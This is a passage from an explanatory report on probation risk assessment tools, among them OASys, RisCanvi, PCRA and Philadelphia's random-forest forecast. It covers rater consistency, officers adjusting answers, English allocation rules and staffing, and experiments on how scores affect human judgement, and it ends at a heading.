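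About one in seven reached a different category, even though the conditions favoured agreement. The staff had just finished training, and the researchers had already collected the facts for them. On the job, officers have to find the facts themselves, and one may never ask the question that brings out the important answer. But these staff had scored only two cases before, and practice might make them more consistent.

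A study of OASys came closer to normal work. As van der Knaap and colleagues recount, Morton (2009) invited a random sample of 296 assessors, and 178 took part. Each watched one of three filmed interviews with an actor and read the usual background papers, so about 60 people scored each case. Morton rated consistency as good for the total OASys score and moderate overall. Assessors agreed most about accommodation, drug misuse and lifestyle, and least about alcohol, finances, and thinking and behaviour. But they could not ask the actor questions, whereas officers normally have a fair amount of freedom in how they run the interview.

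Van der Knaap and colleagues tested how closely two officers agree when each carries out the whole assessment, including the interview, using RISc, a Dutch tool modelled on OASys. They randomly chose 38 officers and paired each with a colleague from the same probation organisation. Both members of a pair separately interviewed and scored the same people, 75 in all, on average 31 days apart. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.68 for the total score and for drug misuse, but only 0.43 for attitudes. Of the eight items on thinking and behaviour, only one reached the researchers' threshold for moderate agreement.

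Two officers' total scores can be more consistent than their individual answers, because one may be stricter about Ryan's attitudes and the other about his friends. These differences cancel out in the total, but the officers' plans will still differ, with one working on his attitudes and the other on his friends. If one officer is stricter about everything, the differences add up in the total.

Van der Knaap and colleagues conclude that the information judges receive is largely free from rater bias, but their results don't fully support this, because two officers can agree and share the same bias. The pairs also worked for the same organisation, and officers in different organisations might agree less, since Thornton found that local practice affects assessments. A longer gap between interviews than the researchers had intended could have lowered agreement if someone's circumstances changed,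 though they thought this unlikely within a month.

The evidence in the LS/CMI manual has the same problem, but worse. In one of its two studies, second assessors saw 91 young people an average of a year after the first assessment, so differences in score might reflect changes in the young people's lives rather than differences between officers. The other study covered only 18 people.

Inconsistent ratings can still contain useful information. In *A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)* (Moore, 2015), Philip Howard analysed how scores changed during supervision. People who did not reoffend started with lower scores than those who did, and their scores fell further. Predictions were more accurate when Howard used the current assessment instead of the first. On average, therefore, officers were noticing real changes in people's lives that a tool using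 only criminal records would have missed.

### Choosing answers to reach a score

An officer who wants a particular result can sometimes get it by changing an answer. Digital forms may make this easier. In *LS/CMI Assessment and Case Management System* (2024), a brochure for the online version, the publisher MHS advertises a real-time calculator that shows how each item affects the person's risk level. The calculator helps officers understand the score, but it also shows them which answer would move someone from high risk back to medium.

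Miller and Maloney (*Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, 2013) analysed a national survey of frontline community corrections staff in the United States and found that some manipulated the information they entered. Schaefer and Williamson (*Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools*, 2018) surveyed probation and parole staff about data entry and departures from the tool's recommendations. They found that various kinds of non-compliance were fairly common, and more likely among staff who had served longer, were emotionally exhausted, or had come to treat the people they supervised impersonally.

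Both studies depend on what staff were willing to admit, so manipulation may be more common than the surveys suggest. They also don't establish how much the altered answers changed the scores. That would be hard to find out from the records, which don't show whether an officer gave Ryan a 2 honestly or to keep him out of the high category.

The motive could lead officers to change answers in either direction. An officer who thinks intensive supervision would make Ryan lose his job has a reason to rate him leniently, while one who worries about blame has a reason to rate him harshly. Practitioners in Thornton's focus groups feared getting a decision wrong and felt impossible pressure to predict the future. Thornton, herself a probation manager, describes their decisions as consciously defensive and warns of a growing aversion to risk. She did not study whether they falsified answers, but the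 same fear could affect a borderline rating even when the officer is honest.

Changing an answer does more damage than an override, which leaves the score as it was. If an officer plays down someone's drug use to keep the total below a cut-off, the assessment may no longer list drugs as a need, and the plan may leave out treatment. A colleague who takes over the case can't tell that the officer disagreed with the tool. Researchers who later test the tool's accuracy will treat the altered answer as true.

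### Completing the form without using it

Miller and Maloney also looked at whether staff acted on the results. They concentrated on people whose employers required them both to complete a tool and to base decisions on it. Most filled in the form when they had to. The researchers then used latent class analysis to group tool users with similar patterns of answers. About half were "substantive compliers", who completed the tool carefully and honestly and tended to use it in decisions. The others complied only formally, filling in the form but often making decisions that did not match the result. This half included the people who manipulated their answers.

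Staff were more likely to comply in substance if they believed in the tools, and if their agency trained them, monitored them and treated them fairly. The agency's apparent confidence in its tool also seemed to matter. A one-time survey cannot show that training changes behaviour, since agencies that train well may differ in other ways. But the results suggest that formal compliance depends partly on the workplace, not only on individual stubbornness.

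Viglione, Rudes and Taxman (2015) interviewed and observed officers in two adult probation settings and reached a less favourable result. According to *Danielle Rudes*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the study, all the officers in the sample routinely used an assessment tool but did not link the scores to their decisions. They administered it in different ways and had little interest in where it came from. They discussed people's risks and needs indirectly, in conversations that lasted either 20 to 45 minutes or 3 to 10 minutes.

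An officer who never mentions the score may still talk to someone about drinking, work or a violent relationship. That is less of a failure than ignoring the problems, and a good officer might help someone more in a 45-minute conversation than by going through the headings on a form. But if the assessment shows a serious drug problem and the officer has only three minutes to confirm an address and set the next appointment, the assessment has had no practical value for that person.

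A wider review found a similar pattern beyond the two probation settings, which can't represent a whole country. Palo Alto University's *The link between risk assessment and management* summarises research on the use of various tools with adults and adolescents. After professionals used a tool, the intensity of their work matched the person's risk moderately well, but their work matched the person's needs only to a limited extent, and many needs remained unaddressed. One likely reason is that a manager can set the frequency of appointments by rule, while dealing with a need requires an officer to plan the work and a clinic or employer to have a place. The review found mixed evidence on whether using tools reduces reoffending, but it found better risk management where agencies introduced the tools carefully, with training and guidelines.

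Colorado Probation's *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools*, a digest of Schaefer and Williamson's survey, lists failures ranging from completing the tool carelessly to not targeting the needs it identified. Officers who favoured surveillance or rehabilitation were less likely to depart from the tool than those who mainly tried to reduce people's opportunities to offend.

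Some of this behaviour is older than the tools. Schaefer and Williamson cite Carl Klockars's 1973 classification of probation officers, which included "time servers" who met the administrative requirements but were otherwise uninvested in the work. Such officers would probably have completed any paperwork they were given, and their indifference to a score is not evidence that they are relying on better judgement.

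Lack of time is another explanation. In April 2011, researchers contacted 2,223 OASys assessors in prisons and probation, and 1,093 answered. Moore reports that over half disagreed that they usually had enough working hours to complete assessments. Among the probation assessors, 29 per cent did not always have enough information about the person, and 31 per cent thought the form made them record unnecessary information. Still, about nine in ten of all respondents felt the information in an OASys assessment supported them well in managing risks and needs. The survey recorded opinions, and the service has since changed its systems, but the responses are some evidence that officers in England and Wales saw value in the assessments.

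### Whether forms narrow officers' reasoning

Some criminologists believe that standard assessments reduce professional skill, which they call deskilling. *Risk analysis and the new practitioner* (2007) used a small pilot study to raise two concerns. One was that officers may need the casework skills the tools were supposed to replace in order to use the tools properly. The other was that deskilled officers with too little time may overstate people's risk and send them to unsuitable treatment programmes, so that some end up in custody needlessly.

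The concern about casework skills applies to the assessment itself, because the officer has to get Ryan talking and then judge whether Ryan believes his own excuse. Dutch officers agreed less when rating attitudes than when rating drug misuse, which suggests that such judgements are difficult even for trained assessors. If years of form-filling made officers worse at these judgements, the scores would become less accurate too, because they are calculated partly from officers' ratings.

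But a small pilot study cannot establish that officers have lost skills, and individual cases that ended in disaster are not much better evidence. Fitzgibbon (2009), in *The conveyor belt of criminal justice*, discusses deskilling in connection with Dano Sonnex, who murdered two French students in 2008 while on licence for earlier violence. Public discussion of the case had already identified shortages of resources in probation and failures in risk assessment and cooperation between agencies. Because all of these problems were present, we cannot tell from the case how much difference a more skilled officer would have made.

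A form could plausibly mislead a competent officer. In *Bias and error in risk assessment and management*, Kemshall (2021) describes a man who loses his job and then commits an offence. He may seem to need a job, but if he offends whenever he is under stress, because it comforts him or restores a feeling of control, a new job will not solve the problem. An officer who has marked employment as a need could easily miss this. Kemshall presents this as a general mistake about cause and effect, though, and an officer could make it just as easily without a form. She also warns that when practice becomes routine, officers can complete every task and still stop noticing danger.

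The best-known evidence against the strong version of the deskilling claim is *Negotiated Risk* (Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull, 2009), a Canadian study that interviewed 71 criminal justice professionals about how they used risk tools. The interviewees liked the tools' apparent objectivity because it made their decisions easier to defend in public. They also insisted that experience and clinical knowledge remained central, and they used their discretion to reduce what they saw as the tools' discriminatory effects. The researchers concluded that risk tools shape discretion but do not eliminate it.

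The interviews by Hannah-Moffat and colleagues are good evidence that professionals had not simply handed their decisions to a formula, but weaker evidence about whether the forms had narrowed their thinking. They recorded how people described their own work, and someone can sincerely believe that they consider everything while asking only about the subjects on the form. The study also did not examine whether the same people had been more perceptive before they had the tools.

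The OASys survey has a similar limitation. More than nine in ten assessors said they regularly used professional judgement to complete an assessment. Seven in ten thought the amount of judgement required was about right, but about a quarter thought it was too little. Much of this judgement may have gone into rating problems that somebody else had selected. HM Inspectorate of Probation lists eight scored needs in OASys, including accommodation, relationships and attitudes. Emotional wellbeing has its own section on the form but is not one of the eight. An officer who believes depression is behind someone's offending can write this in the evidence box, but it will not appear as a scored need.

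OASys also has a questionnaire in which people can describe their own lives, so an officer who reads it may learn about problems that did not come up in the interview. An assessment made without a form is not necessarily broader. The practitioners in Thornton's study did not consider all the risk factors that research supports, and they mistrusted some of the tools that might have helped them do so.

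## How a score becomes a risk level and a level of supervision

Once an officer has finished the form, written rules and software determine much of what happens next. If a rule assigns everyone above a certain score to a particular team, they go to that team whether or not the officer believes the score. England and Wales have such rules, although the officer's own rating of the risk of serious harm also counts. Philadelphia assigned people to supervision levels directly from a computer forecast.

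### Which scores the court team calculates

*Case Allocation* (2014), an instruction from HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), sets out the rules for England and Wales. At the time, the government had split probation between a public National Probation Service, which took the high-risk cases, and private-led companies, which took the rest. The two merged in June 2021, but HMPPS kept the criteria because the computer systems still depended on the old division. Under the February 2026 revision, each person's record gets one of two labels, "Retained/Enhanced Resources" or "Allocated/Normal Resources". For people sent to prison, the label helps to determine when a community officer takes over from one based in the prison.

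The scores the court team calculates depend mainly on whether the court asked for a pre-sentence report. If it did, HMPPS's *Interim Guidance on Case Allocation processes* (2026) requires four predictors, covering any reoffending, violence, sexual offending and serious offending. The last is the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP), which mostly still appears in the allocation instruction under its old name, RSR. An officer who has interviewed the person should use the fuller version of the CSRP, which includes changeable problems such as drinking. The officer also completes a risk of serious harm assessment.

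Without a report, the court team runs a standalone calculator for three of the predictors and does no harm assessment. HMPPS dropped the harm assessment because it took a lot of time and had limited value when nobody had interviewed the defendant. Except in Wales, the team still enters a harm level, but HMPPS calls it only "indicative", and the officer who takes over the case has to review it. If someone already under supervision receives a new community sentence, the court team calculates nothing and the existing officer redoes the whole assessment.

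For someone sentenced without a report, the first allocation may rest on a score from the criminal record and a harm level set by an officer who has never met them. The court team has to lock the OASys assessment before entering the harm level in nDelius, the case record system. Otherwise, OASys may overwrite the new level with an old one.

### How the officer sets the harm level

For a full assessment, officers follow the four-step process in HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020, updated March 2026). They start with the predictors, chiefly the CSRP, which estimates the probability that someone will commit a serious offence within two years. A score below 1 per cent is low, 1 to 2.99 per cent is medium, 3 to 6.89 per cent is high, and 6.9 per cent or more is very high. The average on the community caseload in June 2023 was about 1.6 per cent, and most people were below it. Someone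 at 6.9 per cent is about four times as likely as the average person on probation to commit a serious offence in that period, but if the score is well calibrated, about 93 out of 100 people with that score will not.

The officer then considers what makes serious harm more or less likely in this case, such as untreated drinking or a supportive family. The third step is to assess immediacy, including how easily the person can reach a potential victim. Finally, the officer chooses one of the four harm levels. To choose "high", they should be broadly satisfied that the relevant scores are in the high band or above, or have a clear rationale for why the scores are too low. A "low" rating needs either low scores or a reason to think the scores are too high.

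Officers can disagree with the band but have to explain why. They also see the score before forming a view, so it could anchor their judgement. HMPPS makes exceptions for child neglect and extremism. The CSRP does not predict either, so officers should not use it as their starting point in those cases.

The harm level also affects how much attention a person gets, which gives officers a reason to rate people higher than the evidence warrants. In earlier versions of its guidance, HMPPS told officers not to inflate risk out of anxiety or as a way to get resources. It removed that warning in January 2026.

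### How the score and the harm level combine

The allocation instruction doesn't state the threshold for automatic enhanced resources outright, but its rules for lower scores imply 6.9 per cent. The main combinations are:

| CSRP score | Officer's harm level | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9% or more | Any | Enhanced, automatically |
| 3% to 6.89% | High or very high | Enhanced, on the officer's assessment |
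| Below 3% | High or very high | Enhanced, if the officer shows exceptional circumstances and a manager approves |
| Below 6.9% | Low or medium | Normal, unless another rule applies |

Some people are assigned to enhanced resources whatever their score. They include anyone under Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements (MAPPA), through which police, prisons and probation jointly manage certain violent and sexual offenders. They also include foreign nationals sentenced to at least 12 months in prison, people under certain court orders about sexual harm, people whose cases have attracted prolonged media attention, and everyone whose case is managed in Wales.

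Officers used to answer a set of questions to reach the allocation. The software now calculates it from information already in nDelius and updates it whenever a relevant entry changes.

Suppose a court in Leeds is about to sentence Marcus, an invented British man, for burglary. He has no sexual convictions and MAPPA does not apply to him. His case would go through the rules as follows:

1. The court asks for a report, so an officer interviews him and calculates his scores. His CSRP score is 2.4 per cent, which is above average but in the medium band.
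2. The police tell the officer that Marcus's former partner has called them three times this year, although they never charged him. He has started drinking heavily and recently moved to her street.
3. The officer starts from medium, but decides that he could seriously hurt her at any time. They set the harm level at high and record why they think the score is too low.
4. Because 2.4 per cent is below 3 per cent, the high rating is not enough for enhanced resources. The officer has to show exceptional circumstances and persuade a manager.
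5. The manager agrees, and Marcus's record gets the enhanced label.

The officer has three possible grounds in step 4. The danger may come from a kind of offence the predictor does not cover. There may be clear evidence that Marcus is likely to commit an offence it does cover. Or his criminal record may be incomplete, with good reason to think the full record would bring him to 6.9 per cent.

HMPPS's documents conflict on which of these grounds applies to Marcus. Under the allocation instruction, the CSRP does not cover domestic violence, so the first ground should be enough. The harm guidance says it does cover serious domestic violence, such as grievous bodily harm, but leaves it uncertain how well it predicts offences such as stalking or non-fatal strangulation. On that reading, an officer who fears a serious assault needs the second ground, which requires evidence about what Marcus himself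 is likely to do.

If Marcus's score had been 3.2 per cent, the officer's high harm rating would have been enough to give him enhanced resources without a manager's involvement. The fuller version of the CSRP counts alcohol misuse, so the officer's rating of his drinking could be enough to move his score to that level. At 7 per cent, the rules would have given Marcus enhanced resources whatever his harm level, even if the officer had been sure that he was no danger to anyone.

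The score can therefore move someone up without the officer's agreement, but a low score only makes it harder for the officer to move them up. This design is cautious, and probably sensible if missing a dangerous person is worse than supervising a safe one too closely. It also gives the officer's judgement a role in the middle range. HMPPS reports that combining a score of 3 to 6.89 per cent with a high harm rating improved prediction, although the instruction gives no figures. If that is right, officers notice something about people in this range that the formula misses.

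### From a team to a number of appointments

The harm level also determines which grade of officer can supervise someone. According to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), only fully qualified probation officers can manage people at high or very high risk of serious harm. Probation service officers, a less qualified grade, take low- and medium-risk cases. Once Marcus is rated high risk, he needs a fully qualified officer, the grade with the most severe staff shortage.

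Another calculation produces a management tier. *Tier to Delius*, a page of Ministry of Justice technical documentation, describes the tier as an algorithm's measure of how complex a case is. Managers use the tier to allocate cases and track caseloads. The software updates it as the facts of the case change and writes the result into nDelius. The page doesn't give the formula or its cut-offs, so an outsider can't tell from it how much a person's score contributed to their tier.

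HMPPS has since planned to give the scores more influence. *Managing Workload in England and Wales* (Barrow and Matthews, 2026), by two senior probation managers in Wales, outlines a new model with seven tiers, labelled A to G, and an "increased weighting of actuarial tools in tier allocation". Each tier has a minimum and a maximum level of supervision. The maximum limits an officer's discretion too, since the officer may want to see someone more often than that person's tier allows.

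The chief probation officer announced that these "Supervision Packages" would start on 1 October 2026. Her *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice* (Thornden-Edwards, 2026) describes them as using both assessment tools and professional judgement. *Probation reforms*, a briefing from Clinks, a charity that supports voluntary organisations in criminal justice, explains that the officer's harm rating or a person's MAPPA status overlays the actuarial result. This is meant to give people as much supervision as officers think they need. People with current or historic domestic abuse on their record cannot go into the lowest three tiers, even if their score is low and the officer thinks an incident from 20 years ago no longer matters.

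For new community orders from the same date, judges no longer set a maximum number of days of rehabilitation activity. Officers instead decide how much the person does, and when, based on assessed risk and need, how the person responds, and their progress. A mistaken assessment could therefore lead an officer to require more days than a judge would previously have allowed.

### How Philadelphia sorted people by forecast

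Philadelphia's probation department used to supervise nearly everyone the same way, with a meeting of 20 to 30 minutes about once a month, according to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the United States Department of Justice. The department was short of money and wanted officers who supervised high-risk people to have smaller caseloads. It asked researchers at the University of Pennsylvania for a forecasting tool, according to the institute's *Predicting Recidivism Risk*. Geoffrey Barnes and Jordan Hyatt built it using random forests, a method their colleague Richard Berk had pioneered in criminal justice.

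A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether someone is under 25 and whether they have a previous robbery charge. The software picks the questions that best separate past cases with different outcomes. A single tree tends to pick up accidental patterns in the cases used to build it, so the software grows hundreds, each from a different random sample of cases and with a random choice of facts available for each question. Every tree predicts an outcome for a new person, and the forecast is the outcome predicted by the most trees. An officer could not work out the forecast by adding up a short list of weights, as they could with OxRec or the LS/CMI.

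Berk and colleagues had designed a model to forecast murder and attempted murder. The researchers modified it to cover other serious crimes, including aggravated assault, robbery and sex crimes. "Low risk" meant a forecast of no charges for any of these crimes within two years, according to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (Pa.) Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, an entry in a federal database of evaluated programmes. Someone likely to go on shoplifting could therefore count as low-risk. The tool the department later used sorted each new case into high, moderate or low risk at the outset.

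According to a summary of *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, a report on the Philadelphia system, researchers who use random forests can account for the consequences of misses and false alarms when building the model. One way is to include more of the rare serious offenders in the sample for each tree, so that the trees miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms.

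The cost ratio can change which model looks better. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people will face a serious charge. One model flags 100 people and catches 20 of the 50, so it misses 30 and raises 80 false alarms. Another flags 250 and catches 35, so it misses 15 and raises 215 false alarms. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the first model is better, because its errors are equivalent to 230 false alarms and the second's to 290. If a miss is ten times as bad, the totals are 380 and 365, so the second is better. Someone has to choose the ratio, and once it is built into the model, an officer looking at a "high" forecast cannot see that choice. The English cut-offs of 3 and 6.9 per cent involve a similar choice, but an officer can at least see how far Marcus is from each.

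### What the Philadelphia trial tested

In 2007 and 2008, Barnes and colleagues tested the effect of reducing supervision for the low-risk group. They drew on records of 7,830 people under active supervision in two regions of the city. They used the model to find 1,559 low-risk people and randomly assigned them to standard or reduced supervision. The standard group averaged 4.5 office visits a year, and the reduced group averaged 2.4.

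After a year, the researchers found no significant difference in new offending. CrimeSolutions also reports no significant difference in how many people went back to jail or prison. A later analysis with 18 months of follow-up confirmed the main result.

The trial is good evidence that a department can cut a few visits for people forecast to be low-risk without a large rise in crime. It is much weaker evidence for the forecast itself, because it included no one forecast to be higher-risk and so could not show whether such people would have reoffended more with fewer visits. Perhaps two visits a year make little difference to anyone. The researchers also did not compare the people the model chose with those officers would have chosen. Standard supervision was already light, so the trial tested only a small reduction in contact.

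The National Institute of Justice described the tool as having been in use for four years. It is unclear whether Philadelphia still uses it.

### Why the categories matter more when staff are short

Services in England and Wales have gone further than halving visits, by stopping contact for part of the supervision period. In April 2024, HMPPS introduced a scheme called Reset, which generally suspended contact for the last third of a person's licence, the supervised period after prison. People at very high risk of serious harm were among the exceptions. A second scheme, Impact, followed in April 2025. It limits contact appointments for eligible low-risk people to the first 16 weeks of a community order or licence, according to the *Community Performance Annual, update to March 2026*. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in October 2025 that nobody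 had yet evaluated the long-term effects of either scheme on rehabilitation or public safety. The Philadelphia trial cannot show these effects, because its low-supervision group still saw an officer.

When everyone sees an officer regularly, the difference between low and medium may be a few appointments. Under Impact, it may determine whether someone sees an officer at all for the rest of the sentence. A wrong category also becomes harder to correct. An officer who sees a man every month may notice that he has started drinking again and can update the assessment. Without appointments, the officer has to hear about it from someone else.

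The Sentencing Act 2026 builds reduced contact into many prison sentences. In the last third of the sentence, active supervision stops for some people but continues for others, including those under MAPPA and those probation assesses as most likely to reoffend. Thornden-Edwards explains that the service can resume supervision if someone's behaviour, or information from partner organisations, suggests a material increase in risk. That safeguard depends on the police or a charity noticing the change and reporting it.

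The reason for all this is a shortage of staff. In March 2025, the service had 5,636 full-time-equivalent qualified probation officers, 1,479 fewer than its target. Their workloads averaged 118 per cent of capacity in 2024–25. In 2024, HMPPS found that it had underestimated the staff needed for supervision and related work by about 34 per cent, or 5,400 posts. Even after recruitment and the schemes to reduce contact, it expected to be 3,150 short of the roughly 15,000 staff it needed in 2026–27. According to Barrow and Matthews, the service aims to cut workloads by 25 per cent by April 2027. Part of this should come from time-saving technology, such as automatic transcription, but much of it depends on seeing some people less.

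The group that only qualified officers can supervise has grown. Among people in the community with a known harm level, the share rated high or very high rose from 12 per cent in June 2021 to 22 per cent in December 2024. The National Audit Office suggests that the mix of cases may have changed, partly because courts were giving fewer community sentences. Officers may also have become more cautious in their ratings, but there is no way to tell from the totals. Either way, each extra "high" rating adds to the work of qualified officers, who are already overloaded.

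In 2024, inspectors found that officers had adequately assessed risk of harm in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent in 2018–19. The inspectorate changed its methods between those dates, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the National Audit Office still thinks the available data suggest that the quality of assessments got worse.

These figures measure the quality of assessment and do not show that the tools caused it to fall. Officers were using OASys in both periods, and much else changed. HMPPS blames poor performance largely on inexperience and a shortage of qualified staff. The share of staff with four years' experience or less rose from 28 per cent in March 2021 to 38 per cent in March 2025. HM Inspectorate of Probation has also pointed to the burden that large programmes of change place on overstretched staff, and has seen results improve where leaders paid more attention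 to public protection. An inadequate assessment can still lead to the right harm level. For example, an officer may fail to ask the police about domestic abuse and still correctly rate someone as low-risk because there was nothing to find.

If officers often rate harm without the information they need, a service has some reason to give more weight to a formula, which at least treats the same answers the same way. But if nobody asks Marcus about his drinking, his score may be too low, and if nobody contacts the police, no one will have a reason to question it.

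## Experiments that compare judgements made with and without a score

The English rules assume that an officer who starts from a score can still recognise when it is wrong. Testing this requires an experiment in which people judge the same case with and without a score. Such an experiment might find that the score makes people agree with each other more, makes their forecasts more accurate, or pulls them towards it even when it is wrong. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, if a tool badly misjudges someone, officers who use it properly will agree on a wrong forecast.

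### One mock case and a thousand federal officers

In 2010 and 2011, United States federal probation officers attended four regional meetings to learn PCRA, the federal scoring tool. In *Training to See Risk*, Oleson, VanBenschoten and colleagues used the meetings to test how the officers rated risk. The officers watched a 24-minute mock interview with a man in his fifties who had a long history of methamphetamine addiction and firearms charges, but now had a job, a stable home and a plan for avoiding relapse. They also read his pre-sentence report and his release papers from prison. Each officer then put him in one of four risk categories, using only their own judgement. The next day, after learning PCRA's scoring rules and practising on other cases, they watched the same video and scored him with the tool.

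Of the 1,087 officers who rated him unaided, just over half chose moderate risk, 30 per cent low/moderate, 17 per cent high and 2 per cent low. With PCRA, 954 of 1,049 (91 per cent) chose low/moderate and nobody chose high. The researchers' measure of consensus rose from 0.66 to 0.93, where 1 means everyone picks the same category and 0 means half pick the lowest and half the highest.

The officers clearly agreed more the second time, but PCRA may not explain all of the improvement. They had been trained in between and had already seen the video once, and no control group watched it twice without learning the tool. On the first day, nobody had told them what the categories meant, so one officer's "moderate" may have been another's "low/moderate". Defining the labels might have removed some of the disagreement without any scoring. Measuring agreement by category also hides some of the disagreement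 that remained. The man's correct score was 6, and the low/moderate band runs from 6 to 9, so an officer who scored him three points too high still counted as agreeing.

The researchers say that the officers also became more accurate, meaning that more of them chose the category that PCRA gives when scored correctly. They did not compare the ratings with what the man went on to do. One man's later record could not have shown whether the ratings were accurate anyway, since some people in any low-risk group reoffend. Three of the four researchers worked for the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, whose staff developed PCRA.

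About two-thirds of the unaided officers put the man in a higher category than PCRA did. Oleson and colleagues suggest that officers err on the side of caution because missing a dangerous person has far worse consequences for them than supervising a safe one too closely. That fits what Thornton heard from English practitioners, but the higher ratings are overestimates only if PCRA was right about the man and the officers' labels meant the same as PCRA's.

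The experiment cannot detect automation bias, because on the second day the officers calculated the score and reported the result rather than deciding how far to trust a score they were shown. They made no separate judgement that the score could influence. Officers may also behave differently outside a training room. Oleson and colleagues acknowledge that many federal officers had calculated scores with PCRA's predecessor but not used them.

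Officers who agree on a risk category may still disagree on how to respond to it. The federal officers also ranked the man's three most important needs, but the published results cover only the risk categories. In the Netherlands, Jacqueline Bosker and colleagues asked probation officers to write plans for the same described cases. Officers agreed poorly on the plans even when they had a structured assessment to work from. The service later introduced a tool that also guided the choice of goals and interventions. This made the plans more consistent, but greater consistency doesn't show that they were better for the people concerned.

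### What people did when they saw a RisCanvi-style prediction

A team in Catalonia recorded people's judgements before showing them a score from a version of RisCanvi, the risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Prison staff answer 43 questions about each prisoner, and the software rates the risk as low, medium or high. According to Singh and Castillo (2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*), staff use this rating to support the evaluations they write, which judges consider when a prisoner applies for parole.

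Much of the earlier research used members of the public. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, for example, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked laypeople to predict re-arrests. A further problem with Dressel and Farid's comparison, in which untrained people did almost as well as COMPAS, is that the researchers told participants after every case whether the person had reoffended. No probation officer finds this out so quickly. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) note in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* that people without this feedback did worse than the algorithm.

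Portela and colleagues recruited 541 online crowd workers and 68 people with relevant training or experience. The second group consisted of 25 data scientists and data science students, four criminology students, and 39 professionals from the Catalan justice system. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Participants practised on three cases and learned how each had turned out.
2. For each of 11 further cases, they read the answers to 23 RisCanvi questions and estimated the risk of reoffending within two years.
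3. Most participants then saw an algorithm's prediction next to their own and could change their answer. Some saw percentages and others a score from 0 to 10.
4. Control groups of crowd workers judged the same cases without seeing any prediction.

The researchers generated the predictions with a statistical model they had built from RisCanvi's questions, because it was more accurate than RisCanvi. Some of the professionals believed the predictions came from RisCanvi itself, although the researchers had told them otherwise in the instructions.

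The people with criminological training or justice experience changed their answers most often, in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for the crowd workers and 13 per cent for the data scientists. This is surprising, because one would expect experience to make people more confident in their own view. Most of this group had also said that the expert should keep the final word. In discussions afterwards, data scientists said that when they disagreed with the algorithm, they moved halfway towards its answer. The justice professionals sometimes did the same, but kept their first answer when they felt sure of it.

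As participants worked through the cases, the gap between their answers and the algorithm's predictions also narrowed, even for their first answer to each case. The experiment can't show whether they learned something useful from the algorithm, such as how common reoffending is, or were anchoring on its earlier numbers.

### Whether the Catalan participants became more accurate

The table gives the average AUC for people who saw percentages. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

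| Group | First answer | After seeing the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Crowd workers, third round | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Data science professionals | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Justice professionals, first group | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Justice professionals, second group | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The justice professionals gained most, and the first group of them ended up about as accurate as the algorithm, which had an AUC of 0.75 on these cases. For all the trained participants in the main study who saw percentages, taken together, an improvement as large as theirs would arise by chance in only about 2 of 100 experiments. But only six people in the second group of professionals saw percentages, and everyone judged the same 11 cases. Three of those cases were people who had returned to prison and eight were people who had not, so each AUC is based on only 24 pairs. The first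 group's improvement means that they put about three more of those pairs in the right order.

The control groups give a further reason for caution. In the second round, crowd workers who never saw a prediction had an AUC of 0.65. Those who knew they would see one improved from 0.58 to 0.67, a large gain over their own first answers but only slightly better than the people who worked alone. Portela and colleagues suggest that participants put less effort into their first answer because they expected a chance to revise it. If so, part of the apparent benefit came from correcting first answers that were less careful because participants expected to see a prediction. There was no control group of professionals, so it is unclear how much of their larger improvement has the same explanation.

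The way the score was displayed may also have mattered. With the 0 to 10 scale, the first group of professionals rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, and the second from 0.56 to 0.59. These were different people in very small groups, but the difference is large enough that a service should test its own display before relying on evidence from a different one.

The researchers deliberately included cases that the algorithm got wrong. The right and wrong predictions they report add up to 12 cases instead of 11, but however that discrepancy is resolved, the algorithm wrongly flagged most of the eight people who did not return to prison. The researchers then compared how far participants changed their answers when the algorithm's predictions were too low, about right or too high. Whether the algorithm was right affected these changes less than how many cases the participant had already done.

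Comparing the first two rounds gives a similar impression. On the original 11 cases, the algorithm's AUC was only 0.61, and crowd workers who saw its percentages also finished at 0.61. The researchers then replaced two of the cases, which raised the algorithm's AUC to 0.75, and a new set of workers finished at 0.67. First answers averaged about 0.58 in both rounds. The workers seem to have benefited from a good score but failed to make up for a poor one. However, the control group also did better in the second round, so the new cases may have been easier.

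None of this quite amounts to automation bias. The participants had no interview or file, only the answers that the algorithm used, and the algorithm also had the person's age, sex and nationality. When its prediction was wrong, they usually had no information that could have revealed the error, so following it was not necessarily careless. The professionals complained that they couldn't question or explore the answers as they would at work.

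The participants' confidence hardly changed after they saw the prediction. The group averages stayed between about 3.5 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. An officer's stated confidence in a rating is therefore poor evidence that the score did not affect it.

### How often prison staff disagree with RisCanvi

AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that the final evaluation in Catalan prisons seems to match RisCanvi's in the great majority of cases. The Eticas Foundation, which also examined the system, concluded that staff mostly seem to accept the result by default.

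Some of the match between scores and staff judgements may come from how staff fill in the form. Participants in the study by Portela and colleagues said that they sometimes "compensate", offsetting a high answer on one question with a lower one elsewhere, so that the final score fits what they think of the person. One participant added that some colleagues answer punitively and others protectively.

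If staff usually end up with the same rating as the tool, they usually share its mistakes as well. Singh and Castillo report that an external audit found a high false negative rate, meaning that RisCanvi rated as safe many people who later reoffended. The audit also found that how often the tool wrongly flagged people differed markedly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. When staff rarely disagree with the tool, they can do little to correct either problem, whether the tool is influencing them or they are influencing the tool.

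### Evidence from judges

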